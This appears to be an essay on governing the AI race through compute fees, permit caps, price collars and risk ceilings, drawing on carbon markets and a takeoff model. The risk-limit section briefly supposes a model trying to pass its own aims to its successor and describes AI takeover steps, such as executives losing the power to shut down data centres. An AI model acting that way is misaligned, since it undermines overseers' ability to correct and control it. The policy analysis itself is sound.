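*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a fee that no government would have to impose. An independent body, the matchmaker, would find pairs of AI companies that could gain by sharing compute, data or designs. It would charge them for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Companies would pay because arranging such a deal themselves would cost more, and the matchmaker would exclude any company it caught making deals without it.

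The sharing would speed up AI development and so leave less time for safety research. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra expected damage, an approach named after the economist Arthur Pigou:

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

Here λ is the rate at which safety research progresses, τ is the time available for it before deployment, and D is the damage from an unsafe deployment. The last term is the time lost because of the deal. It depends on k, the factor by which the deal multiplies the companies' combined value, and on μ, the rate at which their value grows anyway.

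Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, τ is two years, D is $1 trillion, k is 1.02 and μ is 0.4 a year. The deal then brings deployment forward by a tenth of a year, and the fee is about $18 billion. If each company is worth $1 trillion, the deal is worth $40 billion to them together, so they would pay the fee. But if D is more than about $2.2 trillion, the fee exceeds the gain and they would not make the deal. That is the right result for a deal that does more harm than good, but the matchmaker would then raise no money from such deals when AI is most dangerous. Kapelko expects the gains to exceed any reasonable fee comfortably, but that is doubtful for a catastrophe that threatens whole societies.

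Kapelko acknowledges that nobody has an accepted way to measure D or the rate of safety progress. The plan also fails if more than a critical share of the research it funds improves capability, because each additional deal then speeds up the race by more than it improves safety. The matchmaker would therefore have to fund only projects whose results have little correlation with general capability, and Kapelko concedes that some of this research would still improve capability.

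Government programmes are another gap, which Kapelko lists as an open problem. A national AI project could ignore a voluntary matchmaker, and a government could persuade its companies to do the same by offering them money or protection from lawsuits. Kapelko's partial answer is that the United States and China already refuse to share AI research, so neither would gain from cooperation without paying for it. But because the fee falls on cooperation and not on compute, a state or company that raced alone would pay nothing towards safety.

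### Why states would find a price harder to trust

Two states could instead each promise to tax compute at the same rate, but a state can return the money to its own companies. In the worked example, a fee of $10 billion for every 100,000 chips leads a company to give up 500,000 of its one million chips if costs turn out as expected. Suppose its government pays back $8 billion for every 100,000 chips used, through cheap electricity, discounted chips or generous defence contracts. The true fee is then $2 billion, and the company gives up only 100,000 chips. A rival that looked only at the tax would see no sign of a breach, because the rate hasn't changed and receipts have risen from $50 billion to $90 billion as the company uses more chips.

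A refund would not have this effect if the government paid the company a fixed sum regardless of how many chips it used, because the company would still save $10 billion by giving up another 100,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore have to work out which payments depend on compute, and some of those payments might be in secret military budgets. A state that owned the developer would be paying the tax to itself.

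The surest way to detect a hidden refund would be to count the other side's chips, and two states that can do that can agree directly on a limit to the number of chips. A cap may also be easier to check than a tax. Weitzman notes that a price is at a disadvantage when measuring an amount continuously is expensive but testing whether someone has reached a given level is cheap. Collecting a tax on chip use requires metering all of it, whereas a cap on installed chips requires only evidence that each side is below its limit.

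A common tax could also upset the balance between the rivals even if both were honest. If it turned out that A would lose a lot by using fewer chips and B only a little, A would use 600,000 chips and B 400,000. An authority over both would welcome this, because it puts the chips where they are worth most. But B would see that its rival had 50 percent more chips, and couldn't easily tell whether this was because A would lose more by cutting back or because of a secret subsidy.

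A cap avoids these problems, but neither side knows in advance what it will cost. In the example, giving up 500,000 chips costs A $15 billion a year if costs are low and $35 billion if they are high. Under the fee, the compute that A gives up costs it $24 billion in either case, not counting the fee itself, which its government could return as a fixed sum. A state losing $35 billion has a reason to leave the agreement, unless it combines the cap with a price so that the cap loosens once restraint becomes too expensive.

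States that agree on a quantity can still use prices at home. For example, a government with a national cap of 500,000 chips could auction permits for those chips to its companies. The chips would go to the companies that valued them most, and the government would learn from the bids what its restraint was costing. The rival state would have to verify only the total, so it would not need to see the bids or trust the tax system.

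## How would a collar on compute work?

A price collar is a cap with a price ceiling and a price floor. The authority issues a fixed number of tradable permits, sells more if their price reaches the ceiling, and holds some back if it falls to the floor. Between those prices, the collar works like an ordinary cap, with a fixed number of permits whose price varies. At the ceiling or floor, it works like a fee, because the authority changes the number of permits to keep the price fixed.

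*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed a scheme of this kind for pollution. A company pays a penalty for each unit it emits beyond its licences and receives a subsidy for each licence it leaves unused. Nobody would pay more for a licence than the penalty or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the two set a ceiling and a floor on the licence price. An ordinary cap is the same scheme with a prohibitive penalty and no subsidy, and a plain fee is the version in which the penalty equals the subsidy. An authority that chooses the penalty and subsidy well therefore does at least as well on average as it could with either simpler rule.

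Pizer (1997) compared the options for climate policy in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*. In his simulations, the best price produced roughly five times the expected gain of the best fixed quantity. A hybrid that sold extra permits at a set price kept most of that advantage, along with the quantity target many governments prefer. The mechanism carries over to AI, but these numbers don't, and neither do Newell and Pizer's.

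### A worked example

Suppose an authority issues 100 permits, each allowing a company to use 10,000 chips for capability research for a year. Together they cover one million chips, the same total as the two caps of 500,000 in the opening example. The permit price, in thousands of dollars per chip, is a − q, where q is the number of permits and a is the strength of demand. If a is 150, the price is 50, so a permit for 10,000 chips costs $500 million. The authority sets a price floor of 30 and a ceiling of 70.

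If a rises to 190, the price under a plain cap would be 90, and the authority has to sell 20 more permits to bring it down to 70. If a falls to 120, the price would be 20, and the authority has to withdraw 10 permits to bring it up to 30. If the authority has only 10 extra permits to sell when a is 190, it sells them all and the price still rises to 80.

| Demand (a) | Plain cap | Collar with a hard ceiling | Collar with a reserve of 10 | Fee of 50 |
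|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 permits at 20 | 90 at 30 | 90 at 30 | 70 at 50 |
| 150 | 100 at 50 | 100 at 50 | 100 at 50 | 100 at 50 |
| 190 | 100 at 90 | 120 at 70 | 110 at 80 | 140 at 50 |
| 250 | 100 at 150 | 180 at 70 | 110 at 140 | 200 at 50 |

A hard ceiling limits the cost of restraint but not how much compute companies use, while a reserve does the reverse. The two work identically until a reaches 180. Beyond that, the reserve is empty and the collar with a reserve becomes a plain cap of 110.

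A fine for exceeding permits can also set an unintended hard ceiling on the permit price. If the fine is the only consequence, a company will pay it whenever permits cost more. The fine works as a penalty only if the company must also give back the extra compute, for example by using fewer chips the next year.

### What happened in carbon markets

California has the most complete collar. Its Air Resources Board began auctioning permits to emit greenhouse gases in 2012 and refuses to sell below a floor price, which started at $10 a tonne and rises each year by 5 percent plus inflation. Companies bought only about a tenth of the permits on offer in May 2016, when they already held plenty and doubted that the programme would survive in court. The board kept the rest and could offer them again only after two auctions in a row had sold out above the floor.

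California first used a limited reserve of permits to contain high prices, then replaced it in 2021 with a hard price ceiling of $65. Companies could first buy from two smaller reserves, at $41.40 and $53.20. All three prices rise each year. Auction prices stayed below the lower reserve price from 2021 to 2025, so California has tested its price floor but not its ceiling. If it sells permits at the ceiling, the board must spend the money on cutting emissions elsewhere by at least as many tonnes as those permits allow. A compute agreement could similarly spend the proceeds on safety research. In the example, selling 20 permits would raise $14 billion. But nobody knows how much safety research would offset the danger from another 200,000 chips.

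The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which north-eastern US states cap carbon dioxide from power stations, uses a limited reserve. Companies bought from it in four years between 2014 and 2024:

| Year | Price that opened the reserve | Size of the reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4 | 5 million permits | Sold out in March |
| 2015 | $6 | 10 million | Sold out in September |
| 2021 | $13 | About 12 million | 3.9 million sold in December, and the price stayed at $13 |
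| 2024 | $15.92 | About 8.4 million | Sold out in March at $16; the price then rose to about $21 in June and almost $26 in September |

The last two rows match the example. In 2021 the reserve was large enough to hold the price at the trigger, but it ran out in 2024 and again in March 2025, when permits sold for $19.76, above that year's trigger of $17.03. Since 2021, most of the states have also been ready to withhold up to a tenth of a year's permits if the price falls too low, but the price hadn't fallen that far by the end of 2025.

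The European Union chose a trigger based on quantity. Each year it counts the permits that companies hold but haven't used. If there are more than 833 million, it withholds some permits from the next year's auctions, and if there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from its reserve. In May 2018 it reported 1.65 billion unused permits, so it withheld about 265 million from auction in the first eight months of 2019. It has since cancelled some of the permits in the reserve, including about 2.5 billion at the start of 2023, so they can't be auctioned later.

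The price of an EU permit rose from less than €10 in early 2018 to about €25 in 2019 and more than €80 in 2022. The reserve probably contributed, since traders knew it was coming, but the EU was also tightening the cap, and gas prices rose sharply towards the end of the period. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, notes that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 percent. That fall reflects the combined effects of the cap, the reserve and cheaper renewable energy, so we can't tell from it how much the reserve contributed. All three programmes provide better evidence of how collars affect permit sales and prices than of how they affect emissions.

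### When investors commit

Collars also affect when people invest. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Barbosa, Nunes and colleagues, 2020) models a company deciding when to build a renewable-energy plant. Under one contract, the company receives the market price but never less than a floor. A second contract adds a ceiling. With a floor of 30 and a ceiling of 70, the company would get 30 when the market price was 20, and 70 when it was 90.

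In the model, the company builds at a lower market price with the collar than with the floor alone, and so commits sooner, even though the ceiling takes away the highest profits. This is probably because the ceiling also reduces what the company could gain by waiting for the price to rise. The model assumes a fixed-size project whose owner faces no competitor, so the result is weak evidence about a race between AI developers.

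In a compute market, the closest match to the renewable-energy company is one that invests in needing fewer permits and can sell the spare ones. A floor guarantees it a minimum return. That is useful if the company moves its business towards serving customers, but less so if it develops algorithms that get the same capability from fewer chips, because the buyer of the spare permits can use similar algorithms.

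Barbosa and colleagues also find that companies invest sooner when they think the government may cut the guaranteed price before they sign. Rivals who expect the terms of a compute agreement to get worse could likewise rush to install chips before it takes effect. To avoid rewarding this, the agreement could base its caps on the number of chips each side had before talks began.

### Compute permits without a collar

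No published proposal appears to include a price collar on compute between rivals, though several include tradable permits. Applying a collar to AI therefore means reasoning from other fields.

Christoph would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would instead limit the power that companies use for inference, because they consider a cap on training too harmful to research. Each company would receive free permits in proportion to its past output, adjusted for an efficiency benchmark. This rewards companies for using less power per calculation, but companies also receive more permits as their output grows, so the scheme doesn't fix the total number of permits. Their proof that companies would do less calculation takes the permit price as given, so it shows that a price reduces use,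 which a fee would also do.

They would also let companies save unused permits for later years. Saving smooths prices in carbon markets, but between rivals it would give one side a legal way to suddenly exceed its annual limit. If A and B each get 50 permits a year and A uses only 40 for three years, A can use 80 in the fourth, while B, having saved none, can use only 50. Permits for rivals should therefore expire or be subject to strict saving limits. Prices would then swing more from year to year, which makes a collar more useful.

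The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, an essay assessing the scenario, the countries in the deal limit their production of robots and compute to fourfold growth each year. In 2032 the US cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and a permit costs about $200,000 per robot. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts a higher price. A price ceiling would settle in advance what should happen if permits do cost more, whereas a plain cap would leave companies to pay the market price, however high.

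The essay calls this limit the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no natural way to divide it between the two countries. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. With a collar, the two countries would also have to negotiate two prices and a reserve.

### How would rivals share a reserve?

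A government that runs a carbon market can release permits whenever its rules allow. But in an agreement between rivals, a reserve that each side controls for itself amounts to a higher cap. The agreement therefore has to specify who can open the reserve and who gets its contents.

Two rival states would probably run separate permit markets, since neither would want the other to buy up its capacity. Suppose A and B each have 50 permits, and the permit price in each country is a − 2q, where a is the level of demand and q is the number of permits. Demand in B stays at 150, so its price is 50. Demand in A rises to 190, which pushes its price to 90. A needs 10 extra permits to bring the price back down to the ceiling of 70.

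| Rule for release | A's permits | B's permits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets permits when its own price reaches the ceiling | 60 | 50 | A gains a lead of 100,000 chips |
| Both sides get the same number when either price reaches the ceiling | 60 | 60 | B's price falls from 50 to 30 |
| Both sides get permits only when both prices reach the ceiling | 50 | 50 | A's price stays at 90 |

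The first rule gives each side a reason to make its own costs look high. The second keeps the sides level but releases twice as many permits as A needs, and gives 10 of them to a side that didn't need them. The third releases the least compute, but it doesn't help the side under pressure, which is most likely to leave the agreement. Equal release is probably the easiest to accept when the sides start equal. If they have agreed on a ratio of 8 to 1, they would have to release permits in that ratio to preserve it.

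An equal number of permits can have unequal effects. A side with idle chips can use its new permits the same day, while the other may have to wait months for chips and a data centre. The parties could reduce this difference by announcing each release well in advance. They could also keep the reserve as a matched stock of chips in monitored buildings, and require both sides' agreement to switch them on. That would make an unauthorised release visible, but it would leave expensive hardware idle and ready to use if the agreement collapsed.

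An international body could hold the reserve instead, but it would need fixed rules and no stake in the income from sales. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses state-issued compute permits as a way to spread the income from AI. A government that paid its citizens an income from permit sales would have a reason to welcome a release from the reserve, since selling 20 extra permits at the ceiling price would bring in $14 billion.

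### Could a side fake the trigger?

A state can push up the permit price by secretly paying its companies to use compute. Suppose B's government gives its companies back $40,000 a year for every chip. They are then willing to bid $40,000 more per chip, so demand rises from 150 to 190 and B gets 10 extra permits. The rebate costs $24 billion on 600,000 chips, but the government collects $17 billion more from permits because it sells 60 at $700 million each rather than 50 at $500 million. It therefore spends a net $7 billion, which goes to its own companies, and gets permission to use another 100,000 chips. A price collar thus allows the same hidden refund that makes states distrust a common tax.

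Price is an especially poor signal when a country has only one or two leading developers. A company that dominates the bidding can move the price by itself, and there is no market if the state owns the only developer.

The trigger could instead be the price of renting chips on international markets, which no single government sets. But in 2025 the market for compute was still "almost entirely bespoke", with vendors quoting each client a separate price (Bloomberg, *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, 2025). Even a standard price would need adjusting for the type of chip and whether the buyer could use it without interruption. Three regulated exchanges have since announced products for trading compute derivatives, but Gupta argues in *AI compute has a governance problem* that their governance hasn't kept pace. A rental price would also rise when more customers wanted to use existing models,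 which has little to do with the cost of limiting capability research. The parties could make manipulation more expensive by using a six-month average, but the trigger would then respond more slowly.

A trigger based on a physical quantity would be harder to fake than one based on price, because rivals can check a factory's output more easily than the motives behind a bid. In *AI 2040*, for example, the main trigger for regulating consumer hardware is output. If production is heading for about twice its current level, governments might introduce tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or do both, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But output doesn't show what restraint costs, so a quantity trigger gives up the main advantage of a price collar. Such a trigger can also be manipulated. Under a rule like the EU's,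 a company could buy permits and leave them unused, which would raise the official surplus and reduce everyone else's supply.

Trading creates another problem if inspectors can count chips but can't see how hard each company runs them. Suppose A runs its chips 80 percent of the time and B runs its own 50 percent of the time. If B sells A permits for 100,000 chips, the total number of chips stays the same, but those permits now cover the equivalent of 80,000 chips running full time instead of 50,000. In *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, Montero (2004) finds that when a regulator sees a company's equipment but not its output or emissions, fixed standards sometimes lead to less pollution than tradable permits, though the best combination of the two is often permits alone. Still, rivals who can verify only the number of chips have a reason to limit trading or allow it only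 within each country.

### A range for quantities

A quantity band sets a minimum and a maximum amount without using a price. Each side might have to keep between 400,000 and 600,000 chips in capability research, or each company might have to use between 10 and 20 percent of its compute for safety. Inspectors would check the amounts, so secret rebates wouldn't matter.

But racing parties have no reason to stay in the middle of either band. Each would use 600,000 chips for capability research and 10 percent of its compute for safety, so the chip band would work as a cap and the safety band as a floor. The other end of each band would have no effect unless circumstances changed. A lower bound on chips could still reassure a party that no later revision would take it below 400,000, as with the moving cap in the opening example.

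A band is more useful if the agreement also sets an average. A company might have to use 15 percent of its compute for safety over two years while staying between 10 and 20 percent at all times. The parties would have to define the average carefully, because a company's compute may grow. If it is four times as large in the second year, using 20 percent for safety in the first year and 10 percent in the second comes to only 12 percent of the total. The reverse order comes to 18 percent, but it delays the research, and the company may not keep a promise to do it later. The agreement could avoid this by letting companies go above the average early on and below it afterwards, but not the reverse.

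This flexibility may not justify much added complexity. Gan finds that in the takeoff model, committing to a constant safety share before knowing how productive safety research will be has little downside, as long as the research doesn't also advance capability. A single minimum is also easier to audit than a band and an average.

An authority can combine a price collar with a quantity band. In the first example, it could withdraw up to 10 permits at the floor and sell up to 10 at the ceiling. The price would determine how many permits companies got, but the total would stay between 90 and 110. A rival that distrusted the price could still rely on the upper limit.

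### Releasing compute when it is most dangerous

The main objection to a price ceiling, which also applies to a fee, is that a discovery may both make companies want more chips and make each chip more dangerous. The permit price would then reach the ceiling, and the authority would sell more permits. A carbon market is less exposed to this problem, because a cold winter or a gas shortage can raise the price without making each tonne of carbon dioxide more harmful.

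In the first example, when a is 190, companies value the first extra permit at almost $900 million and the twentieth at $700 million, or $800 million on average. If the harm from each extra permit is $700 million, selling 20 extra permits produces a net gain of $2 billion. If the discovery has also raised the harm from each to $950 million, selling those 20 produces a net loss of $3 billion.

A reserve of 10 permits does better. The first 10 are worth $850 million each on average, so selling only those gains $1.5 billion if the harm is low and loses $1 billion if it is high. That is three quarters of the gain and a third of the loss from the larger release, because the first permits go to the most valuable uses.

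The authority could also make the release depend on safety evidence. For instance, outside evaluators could test whether the newest models had become more dangerous, and the authority would sell extra permits only if they concluded that the models hadn't. The table assumes that low and high harm are equally likely, and that the evaluators are right 80 percent of the time in either case:

| Rule when the price reaches the ceiling | Low harm | High harm | Average |
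|---|---|---|---|
| Sell nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sell 20 permits | +$2 billion | −$3 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Sell 10 permits | +$1.5 billion | −$1 billion | +$0.25 billion |
| Sell 20 only if the tests are reassuring | +$1.6 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Sell 10 only if the tests are reassuring | +$1.2 billion | −$0.2 billion | +$0.5 billion |

Tests help only if they are accurate enough. If the evaluators were right only 60 percent of the time, selling 20 permits on their advice would gain nothing on average, and it would be better to sell 10 without their advice. Real errors may also favour release, because a company that wants more compute has a reason to make its model look harmless. The numbers are invented. If the harm were catastrophic, and each extra permit in the bad case caused $10 billion of expected damage, selling none would beat every other rule in the table.

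Christoph proposes a more gradual way to reward safety. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. With a multiplier of 0.8, for example, 100 permits would cover 1.25 million chips instead of one million. This would encourage developers to invest in safeguards before the price reaches any ceiling. But the number of permits would no longer fix the number of chips, so a rival would have to trust the evaluations as well as the count. Rivals could solve this by keeping an absolute limit of, say, 1.1 million chips whatever the multipliers were.

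States would find it harder than companies to agree on what the evidence showed. Either side might use a veto over releases from the reserve whenever the other was under more pressure, but the tests would offer no protection if either could approve a release alone. An evaluator that both accepted would have to decide, and would need access to each side's newest models just when a discovery had made them most valuable. If such access is impossible, a sudden jump in the price could still trigger an inspection and talks. The reserve would stay closed until both sides understood why their developers wanted so much more compute.

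## What can a limit guarantee when nobody knows how well safety research works?

Caps, fees and collars all act on compute, which is only a proxy for danger. A regulator could instead limit danger directly with a risk ceiling, a maximum permitted hazard. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A government that wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival might also set a development deadline, which would require each level of capability to arrive at most, say, 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

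A promise to keep the hazard below a ceiling can conflict with a promise to meet a deadline. If safety research works well, a company can get below the ceiling after a short delay. If it works badly, the company has to break the ceiling or miss the deadline. A regulator that must write the rule before it knows which is true can fix either the hazard or the delay and let the other vary. Gan asks what the regulator would need to know to fix both.

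### The least that safety research must achieve

Gan uses the takeoff model described earlier, in which full-speed development lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. "Productivity" is how much protection a given amount of safety research produces. At a productivity of 1, which matches the AI Futures Project's judgments, a month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At a productivity of 0.5, the same protection takes two months.

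The ceiling in the example is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The calculation has four steps:

1. With no safety knowledge at all, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month is 94 percent.) That is about 57 times the ceiling.
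2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. A company that puts all its compute into safety research uses 20 times the usual share but learns only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. At a productivity of 1, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57.

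If a regulator can't rule out productivity below 0.57, no rule can guarantee both this ceiling and this deadline. If productivity were 0.5, for example, the company would need at least 34.4 months and would finish more than 16 months late. To keep the deadline, the regulator would have to raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes that the company spends all its compute on safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none for building the models.

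### Learning first

Gan also describes a plan a company could actually follow, called "learn, then replay". The company stops capability research for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path one year late.

Catching up with the original path takes a smaller share of the company's compute because its stock of chips has grown. Suppose it starts with one million chips and would have used 500,000 of them for capability research. If its compute doubles every six months, it has four million chips a year later, and 500,000 is 12.5 percent of them. It can use the other 87.5 percent for safety research throughout the remaining 18 months.

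Both promises hold under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because training stronger models adds its own hazard, which doubles the total at the end of the path, so safety research has to halve the hazard once more. Capability research also takes some of the compute. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other plan would work.

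If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but the 75 percent assumes a productivity of 1, at which the plan would leave only a 2 percent chance. Lower productivity also makes full speed more dangerous (94 percent at a productivity of 0.5), so comparing 8 percent with 75 percent understates the plan's benefit.

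In exchange for this safety, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is this small only because compute keeps growing. At full speed, five years of service are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years.

Better evidence about safety research would reduce the value customers lose under the guarantee. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below 1, the company would need to stop for only 7.5 months, and could then give customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but still about half of the value over the first two years. At a productivity of exactly 1, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent, because this plan does only as much safety research as the ceiling requires.

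The plan assumes that lessons from weaker models will still protect against stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless during takeoff, safety research productivity would need to be at least 1.07. Stronger models might also make safety research more productive. If they tripled its productivity by the end of takeoff, the theoretical minimum would fall from 0.57 to 0.22, but learning first would still require 0.64. A plan that left more safety research until later might then require much less.

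For a single 12-month pause, though, Gan finds that waiting helps little. Starting immediately is best in the basic scenario. If half of the early knowledge is lost and productivity also triples, it is best to start after about nine months, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent. A company that waits may also break the ceiling before its pause begins.

How much customers lose depends strongly on how long takeoff lasts. If full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, they would wait 48 months for service and lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

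In the model, compute also keeps doubling regardless of what the company earns. In the basic plan, the company expands its compute 32-fold in 30 months with no paying customers, so investors or a government would have to fund the expansion. The company couldn't keep to the schedule without that growth, because by the end capability research alone would need four times as many chips as the company owned at the start.

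### Fixing compute shares instead

A rule that fixes how a company divides its compute makes the delay predictable but doesn't make the risk predictable. In one of Gan's examples, the company uses 7.7 percent of its compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. With this split, takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18, no matter how productive safety research is.

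The table compares this with a company that runs at full speed until it reaches the risk ceiling in month 13, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. In each row, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

| Productivity | Fixed shares: longest delay | Fixed shares: chance of catastrophe | Ceiling: longest delay | Ceiling: chance of catastrophe |
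|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

When safety research is weak, a catastrophe is more likely with the ceiling than with no rule at all, because the company spends years just below the ceiling while the risk accumulates. At a hazard of 0.0492 a month, the cumulative risk reaches 75 percent after about 28 months, which matches the risk of a full-speed takeoff.

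At a productivity of 1, learn-then-replay obeys the same ceiling and leaves a 2 percent risk instead of 65 percent. The regulator therefore can't rely on a ceiling alone, because it allows both ways of complying. The ceiling and the 30-month deadline together guarantee only that the chance of catastrophe is no more than 77 percent. A regulator could get a stronger guarantee by limiting the total hazard over the takeoff period. A limit of 0.1, for instance, would keep the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent, but the company would need enough time and enough productive safety research to stay within it.

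Fixed shares can also make catastrophe more likely. If safety research had no effect, the shares in the example would raise the chance from 75 to 80 percent, because the company would spend longer operating each dangerous model.

Gan tested another set of fixed shares, with about 8 percent for capability research and 50 percent for safety, under ten different assumptions about safety research, including a productivity of 0.25. The longest delay was 11.5 months, and the hazard always stayed below 0.5 a month. This comes closer to a guarantee that holds despite the uncertainty, but it is a very weak one, because a hazard of 0.5 is ten times the original ceiling and would carry a 39 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month.

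### When a rival keeps racing

These results cover one country's AI. Gan also tests such rules in the model of a leader and a follower described earlier. The follower develops AI at full speed whatever the leader does, and it builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

Judged by the leader's own AI, the risk ceiling still helps, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it raises the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country from 80 to 97 percent:

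| Leader's policy | Global risk if danger ends when one country finishes | Part of that risk from the rival | Global risk if each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Only older models may do research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
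| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

The ceiling does badly because it has no effect for the first year, while models are relatively weak, and then slows the leader just as models become most dangerous. The rival nearly catches up during the slowdown. Two highly capable AI programmes then create hazard at the same time, and the rival's has weaker safety research behind it. Making researchers use older models has a similar effect, because it also slows development the most during late takeoff. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

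Cutting capability research further can increase the risk. If the leader devotes only 0.85 percent of its compute to this research, about the minimum needed to stay ahead, its takeoff lasts 47 months and global risk rises from 41 to 67 percent. The common rule that looked safest for three competing labs, with a research share of 0.06 percent, would let the foreign rival overtake after about 14 months.

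The 12-month pause has the lowest risk in the second column, but it lasts exactly as long as the rival needs to catch up, so there is no time to spare if anything goes wrong.

The ranking depends heavily on what happens when one country finishes. The second column assumes that the danger from both countries then ends, for example because the winner uses its AI to contain the rival's. Under that assumption, finishing early is a safety measure, because every month of delay gives the rival's AI another month to cause a catastrophe. Gan stipulates this ending rather than deriving it from the model.

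If the rival's AI instead stays dangerous until the rival finishes too, the ceiling is no worse than racing, but no policy in the table brings the risk below 86 percent. The rival's safety research then matters much more. When the leader puts 7.7 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety, global risk is 90 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the rival builds up safety knowledge twice as fast as assumed, and to 35 percent if the rival keeps its slower pace but also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. This is a reason to share safety research even with a rival that refuses to slow down.

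The 97 percent figure is therefore evidence against a ceiling that only one country adopts and that its companies obey at the last moment, but not against a ceiling that both countries keep or one that makes companies do their safety research early.

### Should the law limit assessed risk?

The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best rule if regulators could carry it out well. Its main complaint about fixed compute shares is that they provide most of the extra time early, while models are still weak. It would rather slow down late, when mistakes are most dangerous and better models can help with alignment.

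Some of Gan's results support this, as long as no rival is racing. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, a ceiling that allows a year's delay leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and fixed shares leave a 12 percent chance. If learning depends on the amount of compute in safety research and not just its share, the chances are 1 and 4 percent. The case for a ceiling is therefore strongest if safety research improves a lot during takeoff and no rival can use the delay to catch up. The AI Futures Project itself notes that spending time at lower capability levels may be better when security is weak, because rivals then have less to steal or copy.

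A risk limit would also reward precautions other than the safer algorithms mentioned earlier. Suppose a company catches a model trying to give its successor the same aims as its own. Slowing down would help, but the company most needs to withdraw the model until it has a good fix. Withdrawing it would lower the company's assessed risk without changing its compute shares. So would expensive monitoring, or giving a named person the authority to shut a model down.

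A limit on risk depends on somebody being able to estimate that risk. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors get the same access as employees and forecast each company's risk over a coming period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their forecasts. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.2 percent, so the company breaks a 1 percent limit. If the most worried assessor gets a weight of 20 percent and the others get 40 percent each, the average is 0.84 percent and the company complies.

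Experience would do little to show which assessor was right. A company with a true risk of 1 percent a month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and one with a risk of 3 percent a month has a 69 percent chance. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence for the lower estimate, and a catastrophe would show who was right too late to prevent the harm.

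Experts disagree by much more than this. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates for similar outcomes are 5 to 10 percent. If an assessor scaled the takeoff model down to a total risk of 5 percent, the hazard would never reach 0.0492 a month, and the company could run at full speed throughout. An assessor who believed the 75 percent figure would make the same company slow down in month 13.

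Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project expects an AI takeover to happen in steps. A late step, such as a billion deaths, may come after governments have lost the power to intervene. An earlier step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centres, would be a more useful threshold but is vaguer and harder to agree on.

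Outside assessment exists, but not in this form. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published a risk report based on access to AI companies, but it contains no numerical estimates of risk. Gan's model assumes that the regulator can observe the hazard, which Gan acknowledges is an idealisation.

Companies would try to persuade even capable assessors that their models were safe, and a government could press the assessors to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove because each estimate is a judgement, whereas records of computing jobs can show that a company broke a rule on compute shares. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends starting with simpler rules, such as a temporary pause or minimum compute shares, and moving to a risk limit only after more preparation.

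## How should limits change as costs and capabilities become clearer?

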